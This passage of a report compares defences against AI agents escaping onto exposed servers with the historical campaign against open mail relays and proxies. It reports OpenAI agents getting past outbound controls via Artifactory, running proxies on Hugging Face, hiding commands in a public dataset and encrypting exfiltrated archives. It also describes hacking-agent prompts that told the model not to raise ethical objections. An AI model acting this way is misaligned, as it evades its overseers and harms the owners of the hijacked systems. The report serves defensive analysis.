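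The growth seems to come more from new products than from people generally becoming less careful, since the Docker figures have stayed near 500. MCP counts have risen from under 2,000 to over 12,000 in less than a year, but Knostic and Censys searched differently, so the comparison is too rough to give a growth rate.

AI coding tools could be increasing the number of exposed servers. Someone who does not know what a network interface is can now ask an assistant to make a server reachable from home, and the assistant may do it by opening the server to everybody. Censys suspects that organisations are deploying MCP servers faster than they learn to secure them, and says that people with very little understanding can now do work that once needed a specialist. Its counts do not separate configurations written by AI from those written by people, so it is unknown how much AI-written deployments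 contribute.

### Criminals on exposed clusters

Kaspersky found one group of intruders while examining a company's containers. The intruders' program scanned random ranges of internet addresses for Docker's default port. When it found an open interface, it started a new container there, installed a scanner in it, and copied itself across along with software for mining Dero, a cryptocurrency. The new copy then did the same. The program needed no central server to direct it, so it could keep spreading as long as people left Docker interfaces open.

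ELLIO's honeypots recorded 20 operators over a year, and mining was only one of their aims. The most common attack installed other malicious software on the host. Some operators added the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Others turned it into a VPN exit or a proxy, and one configuration created an open proxy, which accepts connections from anyone. ELLIO thinks a single operator was behind all three proxy kits it saw and was probably selling access to the proxies, because some versions accepted connections only from certain addresses.

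The attacks on Ray show what intruders can gain from larger machines. In the first ShadowRay campaign, which Oligo disclosed in March 2024, intruders mined cryptocurrency on exposed clusters and stole credentials and data from them. Lumelsky and Elbaz found a second campaign in November 2025, which may have begun in September 2024. In this campaign, a group calling itself IronErn440 sent jobs to many Ray dashboards at once. Each job made the server contact an address the group controlled, so the group could identify which servers would run a stranger's code. The intruders then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster.

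They also tried to avoid notice. Their programs used only about 60% of a cluster's processors and ran under the names of ordinary system processes. They also hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard, which showed 0% while a miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Some clusters had A100s, the type of GPU on which Air and colleagues ran a model's copy of itself. Of the classes in the table, Ray clusters are therefore the most likely to have room for an escaped copy of a model.

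An escaping agent that only wanted a network address and a place to run scripts would use far less of the machine than a miner does, so the owner would be even less likely to notice it. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw one remote shell that had stayed open for 22 hours. The agent might find criminals already using the machine. Several gangs fought over the same clusters, killed each other's miners and changed firewall rules to keep rivals out. Those rules might also block an agent, but a criminal would still control the machine.

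According to Tech Jacks Solutions, TeamPCP's campaign a month later used compromised machines for mining and ransomware, and also as relays for scanning other networks. The relaying is closer to what the July agents did.

### Stolen model access

Criminals steal access to AI models as well as processing power. Sysdig calls the theft of model access "LLMjacking" and once estimated that it could cost a victim $46,000 a day in the worst case. By 2025, according to Sysdig, it had become an organised black market. Proxy servers connected buyers to accounts stolen through exposed credentials and handled billions of tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure use. Open Ollama servers, which require no credentials, also supplied this market.

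Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) reports that between March and May 2026, three operators found honeypots that looked like open Ollama and LiteLLM servers and tried to use them as the model behind hacking agents. Each operator ran the agent program on their own computer and only had to enter the honeypot's address as the place to send prompts. Such servers keep no memory between requests, so the program had to send the agent's full instructions every time, and Zenity Labs could read them.

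One operator sent a 140,000-character prompt with the instructions for Strix, an autonomous penetration-testing tool, and targeted a real French auction site. Zenity Labs blocked the attempt. A second operator sent definitions for 150 hacking tools from a package named HexStrike AI but gave no target, probably to test the setup. The third connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to a LiteLLM honeypot that accepted a well-known placeholder key. The instructions stated that the model had full legal authority and must not raise ethical objections, but the operator's own messages were only greetings and tests.

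Three operators are too few to show how common this is, and none of them completed an attack through the honeypots. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* provides some wider support. It reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the company's AI honeypots and compares rerouting AI work through other people's servers to cryptomining. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks across the internet, has also seen large-scale scanning for open MCP servers.

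The operators in Zenity Labs' cases ran the tools themselves and borrowed the model. OpenAI's agents did the reverse in July, since they already had a better model than almost any open server offered. If a developer halted its agent, an open model server might become valuable, because a script left on another machine could send its prompts there and continue the agent's work. OpenAI's agents are not known to have done this, and the replacement model would usually be much weaker. In Censys' 2025 study, about 87% of the models running on exposed Ollama hosts were smaller than 10 gigabytes, and only about 1% were 50 gigabytes or more.

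## How open relays and open proxies declined

In January 1998, about half of the mail servers in a random sample would forward a message for a stranger, but by August 2002 fewer than 1% would. Both figures come from the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association for companies in the email market, which ran the same test five times in those years. Its measurements are the best record of the decline, although they cover only one kind of mail server.

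### The consortium's surveys

The August 2002 survey described in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) started from the 10,535 addresses subscribed to the consortium's mailing lists. These addresses led to 4,340 working mail hosts, from which the consortium picked 500 at random. A program connected to each host's preferred mail server and tried to send a message from one of the consortium's addresses to another. Neither address had anything to do with the server, so a closed relay should have refused the message. The consortium counted a server as an open relay only if the message arrived.

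In August 2002, 16 servers replied as though they had accepted the message, but only two delivered it. A survey that relied on the replies would have counted eight times as many relays.

| Survey | Delivered the message (of 500) | Share | Refused on seeing the recipient's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 259 | 51.8% | 36.4% |
| July 1998 | 182 | 36.4% | 52.0% |
| July 1999 | 88 | 17.6% | 71.0% |
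| January 2001 | 32 | 6.4% | 81.4% |
| August 2002 | 2 | 0.4% | 90.8% |

The share of open relays roughly halved each year for the first three years. It seems to have fallen faster after January 2001, but the last figure is based on only two open relays in a sample of 500, so the true share could have been as high as about 1.4%.

The sample probably understated the share of open relays on the internet as a whole. People who subscribe to a mail association's lists are more likely than most to work somewhere with a competent mail administrator. The test also reached only servers that receive mail for a domain, so it would have missed an open relay on an office computer with mail software that nobody remembered installing.

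### Why the number of relays rose while the percentage fell

According to Spamhaus, the number of active open relays grew through 2001, levelled off at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002, and then began to fall. The number was therefore still growing while the consortium's percentage dropped from 52% to 6%.

The internet's rapid growth explains part of this. If most new mail servers are closed, the percentage of open ones falls even if nobody closes an old relay, and the number of open relays can keep rising as long as a few new servers are open.

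The two measurements must also have covered different machines, with most of the relays on machines that the consortium's sample hardly included. If 225,000 relays had been 0.4% of all mail servers, there would have been about 56 million mail servers in 2002. Two years later, when the FTC was considering a register of domains that did not want spam, it expected only about 30 million domains to join, based on the .com and .org registries. Many domains also share a mail server.

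Nick Nicholas, a panellist at the FTC's spam forum in April 2003, gave even higher estimates. He said that five blocklists each contained between just under 180,000 and 255,000 open relays. The lists overlapped only in part, and most experts thought that at most half of all open relays had been found, so Nicholas put the total at about half a million. This estimate may be too high, because Spamhaus describes the two longest lists as also covering other kinds of abused machine. Nicholas guessed that most relays were outside the United States, particularly in less developed countries, where an American trade association would have had few subscribers.

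Nicholas also thought that the number was still growing. One internet provider was discovering 400 open relays a day, while blocklists were adding between 50 and 200. But some of these relays may have been open for years, so the rate of discovery does not show how many were opening. Ten years later, Spamhaus dated the start of the decline to about this time.

Spammers needed a supply of working relays, and it didn't matter to them what fraction of all mail servers those relays were. Judged by the number of relays spammers could still use, the campaign had achieved much less by 2002 than the consortium's percentages suggest.

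### Spam without relays

The consortium noticed that closing relays had not reduced spam. Hoffman writes that the amount of spam a typical user received rose significantly in the eighteen months before the last survey, and concludes that this amount "is not related to the number of open relays available".

This conclusion is too strong. By Spamhaus's count, the number of relays available to spammers did not fall in those eighteen months, so the period could not show what a real shortage would do. Spam might also have grown faster if more servers had stayed open. The surveys do show that thousands of organisations could close their mail servers with no visible effect on the amount of spam.

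Specialists disagreed about how the rest was being sent. In May 2003, a subscriber to an anti-spam research mailing list read the consortium's result and asked how spam could be increasing if relays were disappearing. Shafranovich (2003), in *News Article*, passed on a report that most spam came from servers abroad and from hacked or infected machines. Another member, Steve Atkins, instead saw a lot coming from ordinary mail servers and through open proxies, a fair amount through open relays, and only a little from compromised machines.

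Spammers had changed their methods several times before they took up relays, as Michael Rathbun of Allegiance Telecom described at the FTC's forum. In 1995, one spammer sent mail over a dedicated line from a fixed address, and recipients blocked the address. Another then paid other networks to plug in servers for him, and moved to a new network whenever people blocked the last one. A shared list of such addresses, which could protect all its subscribers within half an hour, largely ended this practice. Spammers next used prepaid credit cards to open dial-up accounts, sometimes hundreds at a time. In response, dial-up providers stopped their customers from connecting to outside mail servers.

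Spammers turned to open proxies after mail operators began finding and closing open relays, according to the FTC's June 2004 report to Congress. Matt Sergeant of MessageLabs, an email security company, told the forum that many proxies were on home networks. People had installed a proxy program to connect a second computer to their new broadband line, often without realising that it was open to the whole internet by default. Sergeant estimated that blocklists were detecting about 2,000 new open proxies a day and that the total was doubling every five or six months.

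MessageLabs received about 60% of its spam through open proxies in March 2003. Rathbun checked 4,571 addresses that sent spam in April and found 55% of them on lists of open proxies. Another panellist, Brad Patton, said relays and proxies together carried 40 to 50% of spam, while Nicholas had heard of small providers where proxies alone accounted for 95%. Although these figures describe different networks, and some count messages while others count addresses, they all indicate that proxies had become a main route for spam. Nicholas thought proxies had overtaken relays only in the previous few months.

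Spammers turned to infected home computers almost immediately. A virus, often delivered by spam, installed software that let a spammer send mail from the machine without the owner noticing. In March 2004 Microsoft's anti-spam manager told the FTC that such machines, known as zombies or bots, sent between 15 and 60% of spam, and that the share was rising. One large provider discovered more than 600,000 open proxies or zombies during 2003. The two are hard to separate because the virus often turned the computer into a proxy.

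The change mattered to defenders, though. An owner could close an open relay or open proxy by correcting a setting. A bot was an ordinary computer that an intruder had turned into a proxy, so spammers could now create their own proxies and no longer had to find machines that somebody had left open.

### The end of the Open Relay Database

According to Spamhaus, spammers made little use of open relays by 2005 or 2006. Most blocklists of open relays shut down, and the people who fought spam declared the problem solved. One of these lists was the Open Relay Database (ORDB), run by Danish volunteers. According to *Status of relays.ordb.org*, Thomas Jensen created it in 2001 and it stopped operating on 18 December 2006. The operators explained in their farewell note that such lists were no longer the most effective way to keep spam out, because spammers had changed tactics.

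Redmond Channel Partner's *Open Relay Database Ceases As Spammers Evolve* reports that the number of relays in the database dropped in late 2004 and then stayed at about 225,000 until it closed. This is within the range that Spamhaus gives for the 2002 peak. Some entries were probably out of date, since the volunteers had been doing very little maintenance and owners who had closed a relay or switched it off for good might never have asked for its removal. Even so, the figure makes it doubtful that open relays had become rare in absolute terms by 2006. John Levine, co-author of a book on fighting spam, told the same publication that there were far more zombies than there had ever been open relays.

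Better evidence that open relays had become scarce comes from 2012 and 2013, when they made a small comeback. Spamhaus created about 4,000 blocklist entries for them in those two years, and estimated that spammers were finding and abusing at least 10 to 20 new ones a day. Spammers were still testing mail servers all over the internet, and they found most open relays within days, if not hours.

The relays had become scarce, and spam had not. Spammers gave up relays as other people's home computers became available in much larger numbers.

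### Open proxies today

Open proxies never disappeared. Shadowserver's *Open HTTP Proxy Report* (2023) lists 68,000 open web proxies on 30 March 2023. Shadowserver tested each one by having it fetch an address from an outside service. Its *Accessible HTTP Proxy Report* (2023) lists 1.35 million reachable web proxies on the same day, so about 95% of them were not open to strangers.

SOCKS proxies can carry almost any kind of traffic, which makes them more useful to an intruder, but few of them are open. Censys' *A Tiny Peek Into Unauthenticated SOCKS Proxies* covers about 3.5 million machines that offer the service. Only 73,556 of the services did not ask for a login, and only 968 of those passed on a harmless web request when Censys tested them. Traffic from 232 of the machines came out at a single address in Hong Kong, so they probably belonged to one operator.

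People usually look for free proxies on websites that publish lists of them, but most of the listed proxies do not work. *An Extensive Evaluation of the Internet's Open Proxies* (Mani, Vaidya and colleagues, 2018) collected about 107,000 listed proxies over 50 days and found that a median of 3,283 responded on any one day. *Free Proxies Unmasked* (Mehanna, Rudametkin and colleagues, 2024) tested 640,693 proxies every day for 30 months. On average, 3.36% worked on a given day. About a third worked at least once, and only 12,269 responded to more than 90% of their tests.

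An unreliable list hinders a program much less than it hinders a person. Mehanna and colleagues' software tested up to 320 proxies at a time, and an escaping agent could write something similar in minutes. The agent faces a greater risk from the proxy's operator, who can read or alter unencrypted traffic. Nearly 17,000 of the proxies in Mehanna and colleagues' study changed the test page, though their operators didn't necessarily have bad intentions. Mani and colleagues found some proxies that added malicious software to the programs people downloaded through them.

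It is also unclear how many of these proxies are open by mistake. Mehanna and colleagues found signs of MikroTik routers at 42,206 of the proxies' addresses and identified hundreds of known flaws in MikroTik's software. They suspect that intruders set up some of the proxies by exploiting such flaws. Where that happened, telling the owner to add a password would not be enough, because an intruder had already taken over the machine.

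### Residential proxy networks

Much of the traffic that once went through open proxies now goes through residential proxy networks, which rent out access to home and office internet connections. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) lists products that contain the proxy software, including cheap picture frames, streaming boxes, phone and television apps, browser extensions and pirated games. Customers want residential IP addresses because websites are less likely to block a household than a data centre.

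Proxy botnets can be far larger than the remaining supply of open proxies. Lumen, a network company, calls a proxy botnet small if it has fewer than 40,000 addresses and says that large ones generally have millions. By that standard, the 68,000 open web proxies counted by Shadowserver would together make up one fairly modest network.

Google and its partners acted against three large operations in 2026:

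- In January they took down domains that controlled IPIDEA, which had advertised more than 6.1 million addresses, updated daily, according to The Hacker News (2026). Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* adds that Google had seen all those groups use the network within seven days.
- In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, as Krebs (2026) reports in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet*. Google (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices.
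- In November they dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that the boxes came with the malicious software and that the action probably cut off more than 10 million other devices.

Adding these numbers together could count the same device more than once, because operators resell each other's capacity and a single television box may carry software from several proxy companies. Reselling also makes the networks hard to suppress. After the action against IPIDEA, Google saw that operators who lost their own devices bought capacity from competitors and carried on as resellers.

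Unlike open relays and open proxies, residential proxies cost money. A criminal business can easily pay for them, but an escaping agent would need funds or an exposed credential for somebody else's account. Closing free resources might therefore hinder an agent more than it hindered spammers, as long as the agent has no money and cannot break into machines itself.

The payment barrier is not completely secure. Krebs reports that the operators of the Kimwolf botnet used a vulnerability in residential proxy services to reach other devices on the proxies' home networks, and infected millions of television boxes. Dozens of proxy companies fixed their systems after the security firm Synthient published its research in January 2026.

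### Which measure closed the relays

Blocklists, safer defaults, the replacement of old software and the departure of spammers all came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Redmond Channel Partner credits both blocklists and defaults, and Spamhaus describes them as working at the same time. When a relay was blocklisted, recipients rejected the organisation's legitimate mail, which gave the relay's owner a reason to upgrade to new mail software that was closed by default. Both the blocklist and the default were necessary in such cases, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

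Some owners had their own reasons to close their relays. Strauser (2005) writes in *History of SMTP* that administrators noticed sudden jumps in their metered internet bills and in complaints. They might have closed their relays to save money even without blocklists.

The consortium's percentages help a little with the question of software turnover, because they show that many owners in this group must have closed or replaced servers that had been open. If nobody had ever closed an old relay and every new server had been closed, the number of servers would have had to grow eightfold between January 1998 and January 2001 to bring the open share down from 51.8% to 6.4%. That is a lot, though perhaps not impossible for the internet of those years. The fall to 0.4% by August 2002 would have required a further sixteenfold growth in nineteen months, which is not believable. The percentages don't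 show why owners acted, and because the share halved steadily before 2001, they also don't show when any one measure began to work.

The counts are harder to interpret because spammers moved away from relays. Blocklists generally found a relay because somebody had sent spam through it. Once spammers preferred proxies and bots, they would have drawn attention to fewer relays, and the number of active relays would have fallen even if no server had changed. Owners whose relays nobody abused also had less reason to close them, which might explain why ORDB's total stopped falling after 2004.

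After 2006, most of the dedicated relay blocklists were gone but the safer software remained, so the following years are a rough test of the defaults. If the blocklists had been almost the only thing keeping relays closed, relays should have returned in large numbers. Spamhaus saw 10 to 20 newly abused relays a day in 2013, whereas one provider alone had been finding 400 a day ten years earlier. Most of the relays Spamhaus saw were caused by badly matched security appliances, and only some by administrators who had opened a server on purpose, believing that spammers no longer looked for relays. The two rates do not measure the same thing, and owners whose servers sent spam could still end up on general blocklists. But the comparison suggests that safer defaults kept most servers closed after the campaign ended.

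There is less evidence about what reduced the number of open proxies. Blocklists kept out much of the spam that came through them, but as Sergeant pointed out at the FTC's forum, the owners never noticed. A home user's own mail went through the internet provider's server, so it still arrived when the home address was on a blocklist. That is probably one reason open proxies were multiplying in 2003, when many recipients were already using blocklists against them. Nobody seems to have surveyed proxies repeatedly, as the consortium did for mail servers. Shadowserver's figures show that a large majority of reachable web proxies now refuse requests from strangers, but not when or why that became normal.

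## Blocklists

In 1997 two internet engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam or done something else they objected to. They first distributed it as a feed for routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, so that subscribers could block all traffic from those addresses (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). Many network managers wanted to refuse only the email, so Rand and Vixie also put the list into the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The DNS version soon became more popular, and other people copied the method for their own lists, including lists of open relays.

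### One lookup, step by step

A DNS blocklist contains a specially made name for every address on it. Levine's example is a list called bad.example.com with an entry for the address 192.0.2.99. When a machine at that address connects to a mail server that uses the list, the following happens:

1. The mail server reverses the four numbers of the caller's address, which gives 99.2.0.192.
2. It adds the name of the list and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com, as if it wanted to visit a website there.
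3. The list's DNS server answers 127.0.0.2, which by convention means that the address is on the list. For any other address it would answer that the name does not exist, and the mail server would accept the connection.
4. The mail server refuses the mail. Its error message often gives the reason for the listing, which it gets from a text record under the same name.

Addresses that begin with 127 always refer to the machine that is using them, so a program that mistakes the answer for a real address won't send traffic to anyone else. Different answers can stand for different reasons for listing an address. If 127.0.0.2 means an open relay and 127.0.0.4 means malicious software, 127.0.0.6 can mean both. Reversing the address lets a single wildcard entry cover a whole range, such as all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2. This saves space but makes it easy to list other addresses near the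 offending one.

The check takes a mail server very little work, because the server stores recent answers and organisations that use a list heavily usually keep a copy of it. O'Reilly's *How DNSBL Works* describes the lookup as a built-in feature of Sendmail, a widely used mail server, so an administrator only had to switch it on and choose a list.

### Why owners closed their relays

Suppose a small manufacturer's mail server, at 192.0.2.99, is an open relay. A spammer sends thousands of messages through it, and a blocklist soon adds its address. When a salesperson at the company then emails a quotation to a customer, the customer's mail server finds the address on the blocklist, refuses the message and gives the reason. The manufacturer's server returns the message to the salesperson, who complains to the administrator. According to Spamhaus, administrators in this position upgraded their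 software, corrected its settings and then asked the blocklist to remove their address.

Refusing a server's mail affected the people responsible for it, even if the blocklist's operator had no idea who owned the server. The owner kept losing business until somebody closed the relay, whereas an owner could ignore a warning letter without losing any. The administrator could usually fix the problem, and the operator could check the fix by trying to send another message through the server.

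All of this depended on other administrators using the list. Lewis and Sergeant (2012) point out in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* that a blocklist has no effect unless people use it, and that tens of thousands of sites use the popular ones. An owner whose server was on a list with few users might have lost an occasional message and never found out why.

Lewis and Sergeant write that the original blocklist drove spammers off their own fixed addresses. Blocklists of open relays were partly a response to this.

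### MAPS and its critics

Rand and Vixie's list became the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL), published by the Californian non-profit Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). MAPS also published the Relay Spam Stopper, a separate list of open relays. The journalist Declan McCullagh examined spam statistics and found the relay list far more effective in practice than the RBL. *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List* (McCullagh, 2001) explains that MAPS updated the relay list faster and partly automatically.

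The RBL required more judgement, and it was the list that companies sued over. MAPS wanted email marketers to use "double opt-in", in which a person asks for mail on a website and then confirms the request by replying to a message. In July 2000, after MAPS threatened to list Yesmail, a marketer with a database of 12 million email accounts, a judge in Chicago temporarily forbade the listing (Computerworld, 2000). Later that year a judge in Denver issued a similar order after MAPS moved to list 150 mail servers of another marketer, Exactis (Computerworld, *Restraining order placed on antispam group*). Exactis's parent company complained of "extortionate vigilante control of the Internet" (quoted in ClickZ, *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS*).

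Other judges sided with MAPS. The polling company Harris Interactive sued MAPS and several internet providers that used its list, including AOL and Microsoft. ClickZ's *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case* reports that a judge refused to order Harris's removal from the list. AOL and Microsoft's Hotmail later let Harris's mail through anyway. InternetNews' *MAPS, Harris Interactive Put Aside Differences* (2001) reports that MAPS kept Harris on the list until August 2001, when the company agreed to make new panel members confirm that they wanted its mail. Yesmail had also agreed to use only fully verified lists, so MAPS changed both companies' practices even though it lost the first ruling against Yesmail.

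The dispute with the web-hosting company Media3 was about collateral damage, the blocking of people who have done nothing wrong. In 2000 MAPS listed six blocks of Media3's addresses, about 1,500 addresses, because the company hosted websites that sold software for sending bulk email. According to Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware (Updated)*, MAPS did not allege that any of these addresses had sent spam. It wanted Media3 to change its rules for customers, who included the town of Cary in North Carolina and Peacefire, a group of young people who campaigned against web filters.

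Mail servers that used the DNS version of the RBL refused only email from these addresses. Networks that used the router feed also cut off the websites, which Peacefire learned from confused readers. Slashdot's article is hostile to MAPS, and some of its readers replied that very few networks used the feed. But in 1997 Vixie himself had said of listing web hosts that "it's censorship of something that isn't spam". Strauser describes how some operators of relay lists also listed whole blocks of addresses, which some people in the debate thought would put extra pressure on the relays' administrators.

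Media3 sued MAPS in December 2000, and the following month a federal judge refused to order MAPS to remove the company from its list. According to McCullagh, the judge doubted that calling Media3 "spam-friendly" was defamatory, since "the statement appears to be accurate". The two sides settled in August 2001 on confidential terms, and MAPS took Media3 off the list, according to InternetNews' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001).

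Later lawsuits against other blocklists rarely won much money. A marketing company won $11,715,000 from Spamhaus by default, but the courts cut the award to $27,002 and then to $3 (Justia, *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project*, 2011). Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that another judge refused an injunction against the blocklist SpamCop, relying on the US Communications Decency Act. More recently, a company named DatabaseUSA won a default judgment against Spamhaus for defamation. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that the company asked for one dollar and a published correction. Even when the final award is small, a volunteer who keeps a list might be unable to afford to defend a case like these.

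The Yesmail, Exactis, Harris and Media3 disputes were about what counts as acceptable marketing or hosting, but anyone can check whether a server is an open relay by sending a test message. This gave relay lists a firmer basis than the RBL, though they still needed careful operators. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that a blocklist publish its criteria, let entries expire, answer removal requests within two days and never charge for removal. They also warn that some operators shut down their blocklists by listing the entire internet, sometimes without notice, which can make every server still using such a list reject all its mail.

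### Chat networks and open proxies

Internet Relay Chat (IRC) networks had their own reasons to refuse open proxies, which people used to flood chat rooms with messages or to return after a ban. A chat server sees the address of everyone who connects, so it can check each address against a blocklist, as a mail server does, and can also test it directly for an open proxy.

DALnet's *Open Proxies and Compromised Hosts* describes how one large chat network finds and bans open proxies. DALnet scans each user's address for several kinds of open proxy when they connect, and treats the connection as permission to scan. It also consults outside blocklists. HOPM, a program that runs such tests for chat servers, tries to make the suspected proxy connect to another machine, usually the chat server itself. If that connection arrives, the proxy is open. When DALnet finds an open proxy, it bans the address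 for 30 minutes and explains how to secure the proxy.

These bans protect the chat network, but like the mail blocklists they put little pressure on the proxies' owners. The ban message goes to the stranger using the proxy, so the owner sees it only if they also use DALnet.

### The conditions for exposed endpoints

Blocklists could put pressure on the owners of mail relays because receiving servers could refuse the spam, the relay kept the same address, and the refusals hurt the owner. Enough administrators also had to trust whoever kept the list. Exposed endpoints meet all four conditions poorly, though some endpoints do worse than others.

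Spam has to pass through the recipient's mail server, which can check the sender against a blocklist before accepting anything. Code on an exposed endpoint can contact almost any service on the internet, and many of those services do not check a blocklist. Some of an agent's work, such as running a script or storing a file, involves no other service. An agent can also avoid direct contact with its target. In July, OpenAI's agents used a public Hugging Face dataset to pass commands to servers they had taken over, so the requests for those commands came from Hugging Face's own servers, which the company could hardly put on a blocklist.

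Spam was also easier to catch because a relay sent thousands of messages to different places, so the first recipients could warn the others. An escaping agent may attack only one company, in which case no earlier victim could have added the address to a blocklist.

Cloud addresses are also harder to list accurately. A company's mail server could keep the same address for years, but a cloud container may last only minutes and may share its address with other customers, so a listing can arrive too late or affect the wrong person. DroneBL's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells people whose addresses are on its list of proxies and infected machines that they probably did nothing wrong, because internet providers often reassign addresses. Listing a cloud platform's shared addresses would repeat the Media3 dispute with many more bystanders. Spamhaus publishes a list for blocking all traffic at routers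 and firewalls, and recommends updating it about once a day because it changes slowly, but containers come and go much faster than that.

The container on Modal stayed in use for about four days. Levine describes blocklists that can change every few minutes, so one could have listed the container while it was still in use if somebody had noticed the abuse and reported it. Hugging Face also describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes in the attack, which would have been harder to list in time.

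Even if the container had been put on a blocklist promptly, its owner might not have cared. The application received programs and returned results, so the owner would probably not have noticed if Hugging Face and every paste site had refused its traffic. Refusal would affect Ray clusters and notebook servers more because they download software, datasets and models, often from a few large sites. If those sites refused their requests and explained why, the owners' work would stop, much as a relay owner's mail did. This is the closest equivalent to the pressure that blocklists put on relay owners, but site operators have little reason to apply it. Mail administrators refused relays because the spam was reaching their own users, whereas an exposed cluster that downloads a software package does the package site no harm.

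It is still unclear who would keep the list. Listing a machine because it runs anyone's code is a factual claim, like listing an open relay, and should be easier to defend than an accusation of being spam-friendly. But the claim is harder to verify, because a conclusive test means running a program on somebody else's computer. Without that test, the list would include honeypots and servers that refuse strangers. Mistakes would also be more serious than on a mail blocklist, because a refused email comes back with a reason, while a blocked connection may fail without one.

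### A directory for abusers

Spammers could use a public list of open relays to find servers to send mail through. The DNS format hides the entries a little, since a caller has to look up a specific address to learn whether it is listed. But a program making 10,000 lookups a second could try all of the about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses in five days. Operators also gave heavy users copies of the whole list.

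A public blocklist of open mail relays could help spammers find them, but listing partly made up for this because many recipients refused mail from relays on popular blocklists. Listing an exposed compute endpoint doesn't affect how well it runs code. If few services act on the list, its main effect could be to help agents find exposed endpoints.

How much a public blocklist helps abusers depends on what they can already find. Shodan's customers can search for exposed Docker interfaces, and intruders scan for them constantly, so a blocklist of those would tell abusers little they couldn't already learn. Softpedia's *Scans and removals are completely automated* describes proxyBL, which built its blocklist by searching the web for published lists of open proxies, which abusers could also have read. It was tracking 126,857 possible proxies and had confirmed 4,479. General scanners do not recognise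 a custom application like the one on Modal, so a public blocklist might be the only place an agent could learn of it.

An operator could instead publish a hash of each entry, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. This would not protect numerical addresses, because a computer can quickly hash all 4.3 billion of them and compare the results. Hashing could protect long, random hostnames. The operator could also share the list with only a few organisations, but then fewer services would refuse the traffic and the owners would feel less pressure.

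### Narrower lists

Cloud platforms could exchange the hostnames of abused applications. Unlike a shared address, a hostname often identifies a single customer's application. DNS blocklists of hostnames already exist, and mail filters have used them to check links in messages. They work like address blocklists, except that the name is not reversed for the lookup. Such a list would be most useful to whoever carries the agent's traffic to the application, because a site that the application contacts receives only a numerical address.

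However, new hostnames are easy to get. In May, OpenAI's agents deployed two proxies on Hugging Face within 20 minutes. It would also be simpler to tell the platform that hosts the application than to add the application to a blocklist. Once Modal knew about the July container, it closed the container off, which protected everyone, including services that would never have subscribed to a list.

Exchanging such names may be more useful for investigations than for blocking. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files in the agents' storage account at Organization 1 and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported that it had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation, which helped show that both companies were looking at the same incident. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier, so the companies might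 have made the connection sooner if they had regularly exchanged lists of abused accounts and hostnames.

The services that agents use for storage and messages, such as paste sites and webhooks, could also refuse them, as chat networks refuse proxies. Their operators can see individual accounts and patterns of use, which are more informative about a caller than its address. For example, the script on Hugging Face's servers checked for commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day from each server.

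But many legitimate programs also check for updates every few seconds, and the messages' contents may reveal nothing. According to Hugging Face's account, reproduced by Schneier, the agents encrypted their payloads and split them into pieces. In one case they encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, divided it into five parts and uploaded those to a public dataset. An agent that one service turns away can also try another, and many websites let people post text. Refusals by a few large services would mostly just slow the agent down, unless smaller services refused it too.

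AI developers are in the best position to use a blocklist because they can apply it to their own agents' outgoing traffic. A developer knows which traffic comes from its agents and can block it before it leaves, without publishing anything or needing the endpoint owner's cooperation. The list could include known open proxies and exposed endpoints, as well as paste sites and tunnelling services that the agents have no reason to use.

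A blocklist works only if every route out enforces it. On the night of 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent from reaching the internet directly, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. The list will also be incomplete, and an agent can keep trying addresses until it finds one that isn't listed. For agents that need only a few outside services, allowing only those services is safer. After the incident, OpenAI went further and at first denied its research workloads all outbound access.

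A blocklist makes more sense for agents that have to browse the open web, since nobody can list in advance every site they might need. It could keep agents off an exposed Docker interface that scanners have already found. It probably would not have kept agents off the application on Modal, which nobody is known to have reported before the agents found it.

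## Secure defaults

A default is the setting a program has when its owner first installs it. A secure default keeps strangers out until the owner deliberately changes it, so it mainly prevents accidental exposure. It covers every machine whose owner never thinks about who can connect. It also takes effect before anyone outside knows that a machine exists, while a blocklist can only help once somebody has noticed the machine.

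The two defaults that matter most for exposed endpoints are the address a program listens on and whether it requires a login. If a program listens only on "localhost", only programs on the same machine can reach it. If it listens on every address, usually written as 0.0.0.0 in settings files, anyone on the internet may be able to connect unless a firewall blocks them.

A new default is slow to reach old machines. Suppose 1,000 machines run an open version of a program, every new installation is closed, and owners replace a quarter of the remaining old machines each year. After one year 750 are still open, after four years 316, and after eight years 100. The number of open machines falls more slowly if owners copy their old settings to the new machines.

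### Sendmail

Sendmail was the mail server on most Unix systems in the 1990s, so its default determined whether servers across a large part of the internet relayed mail for strangers. Shapiro and Allman (1999) write in *Sendmail Evolution* that relaying for anyone had been an acceptable and even desirable default for more than 15 years, until spam grew. Allman created Sendmail, and Shapiro was one of its main developers. Version 8.9, released on 19 May 1998 (Sendmail, 2014), refused by default to relay for strangers.

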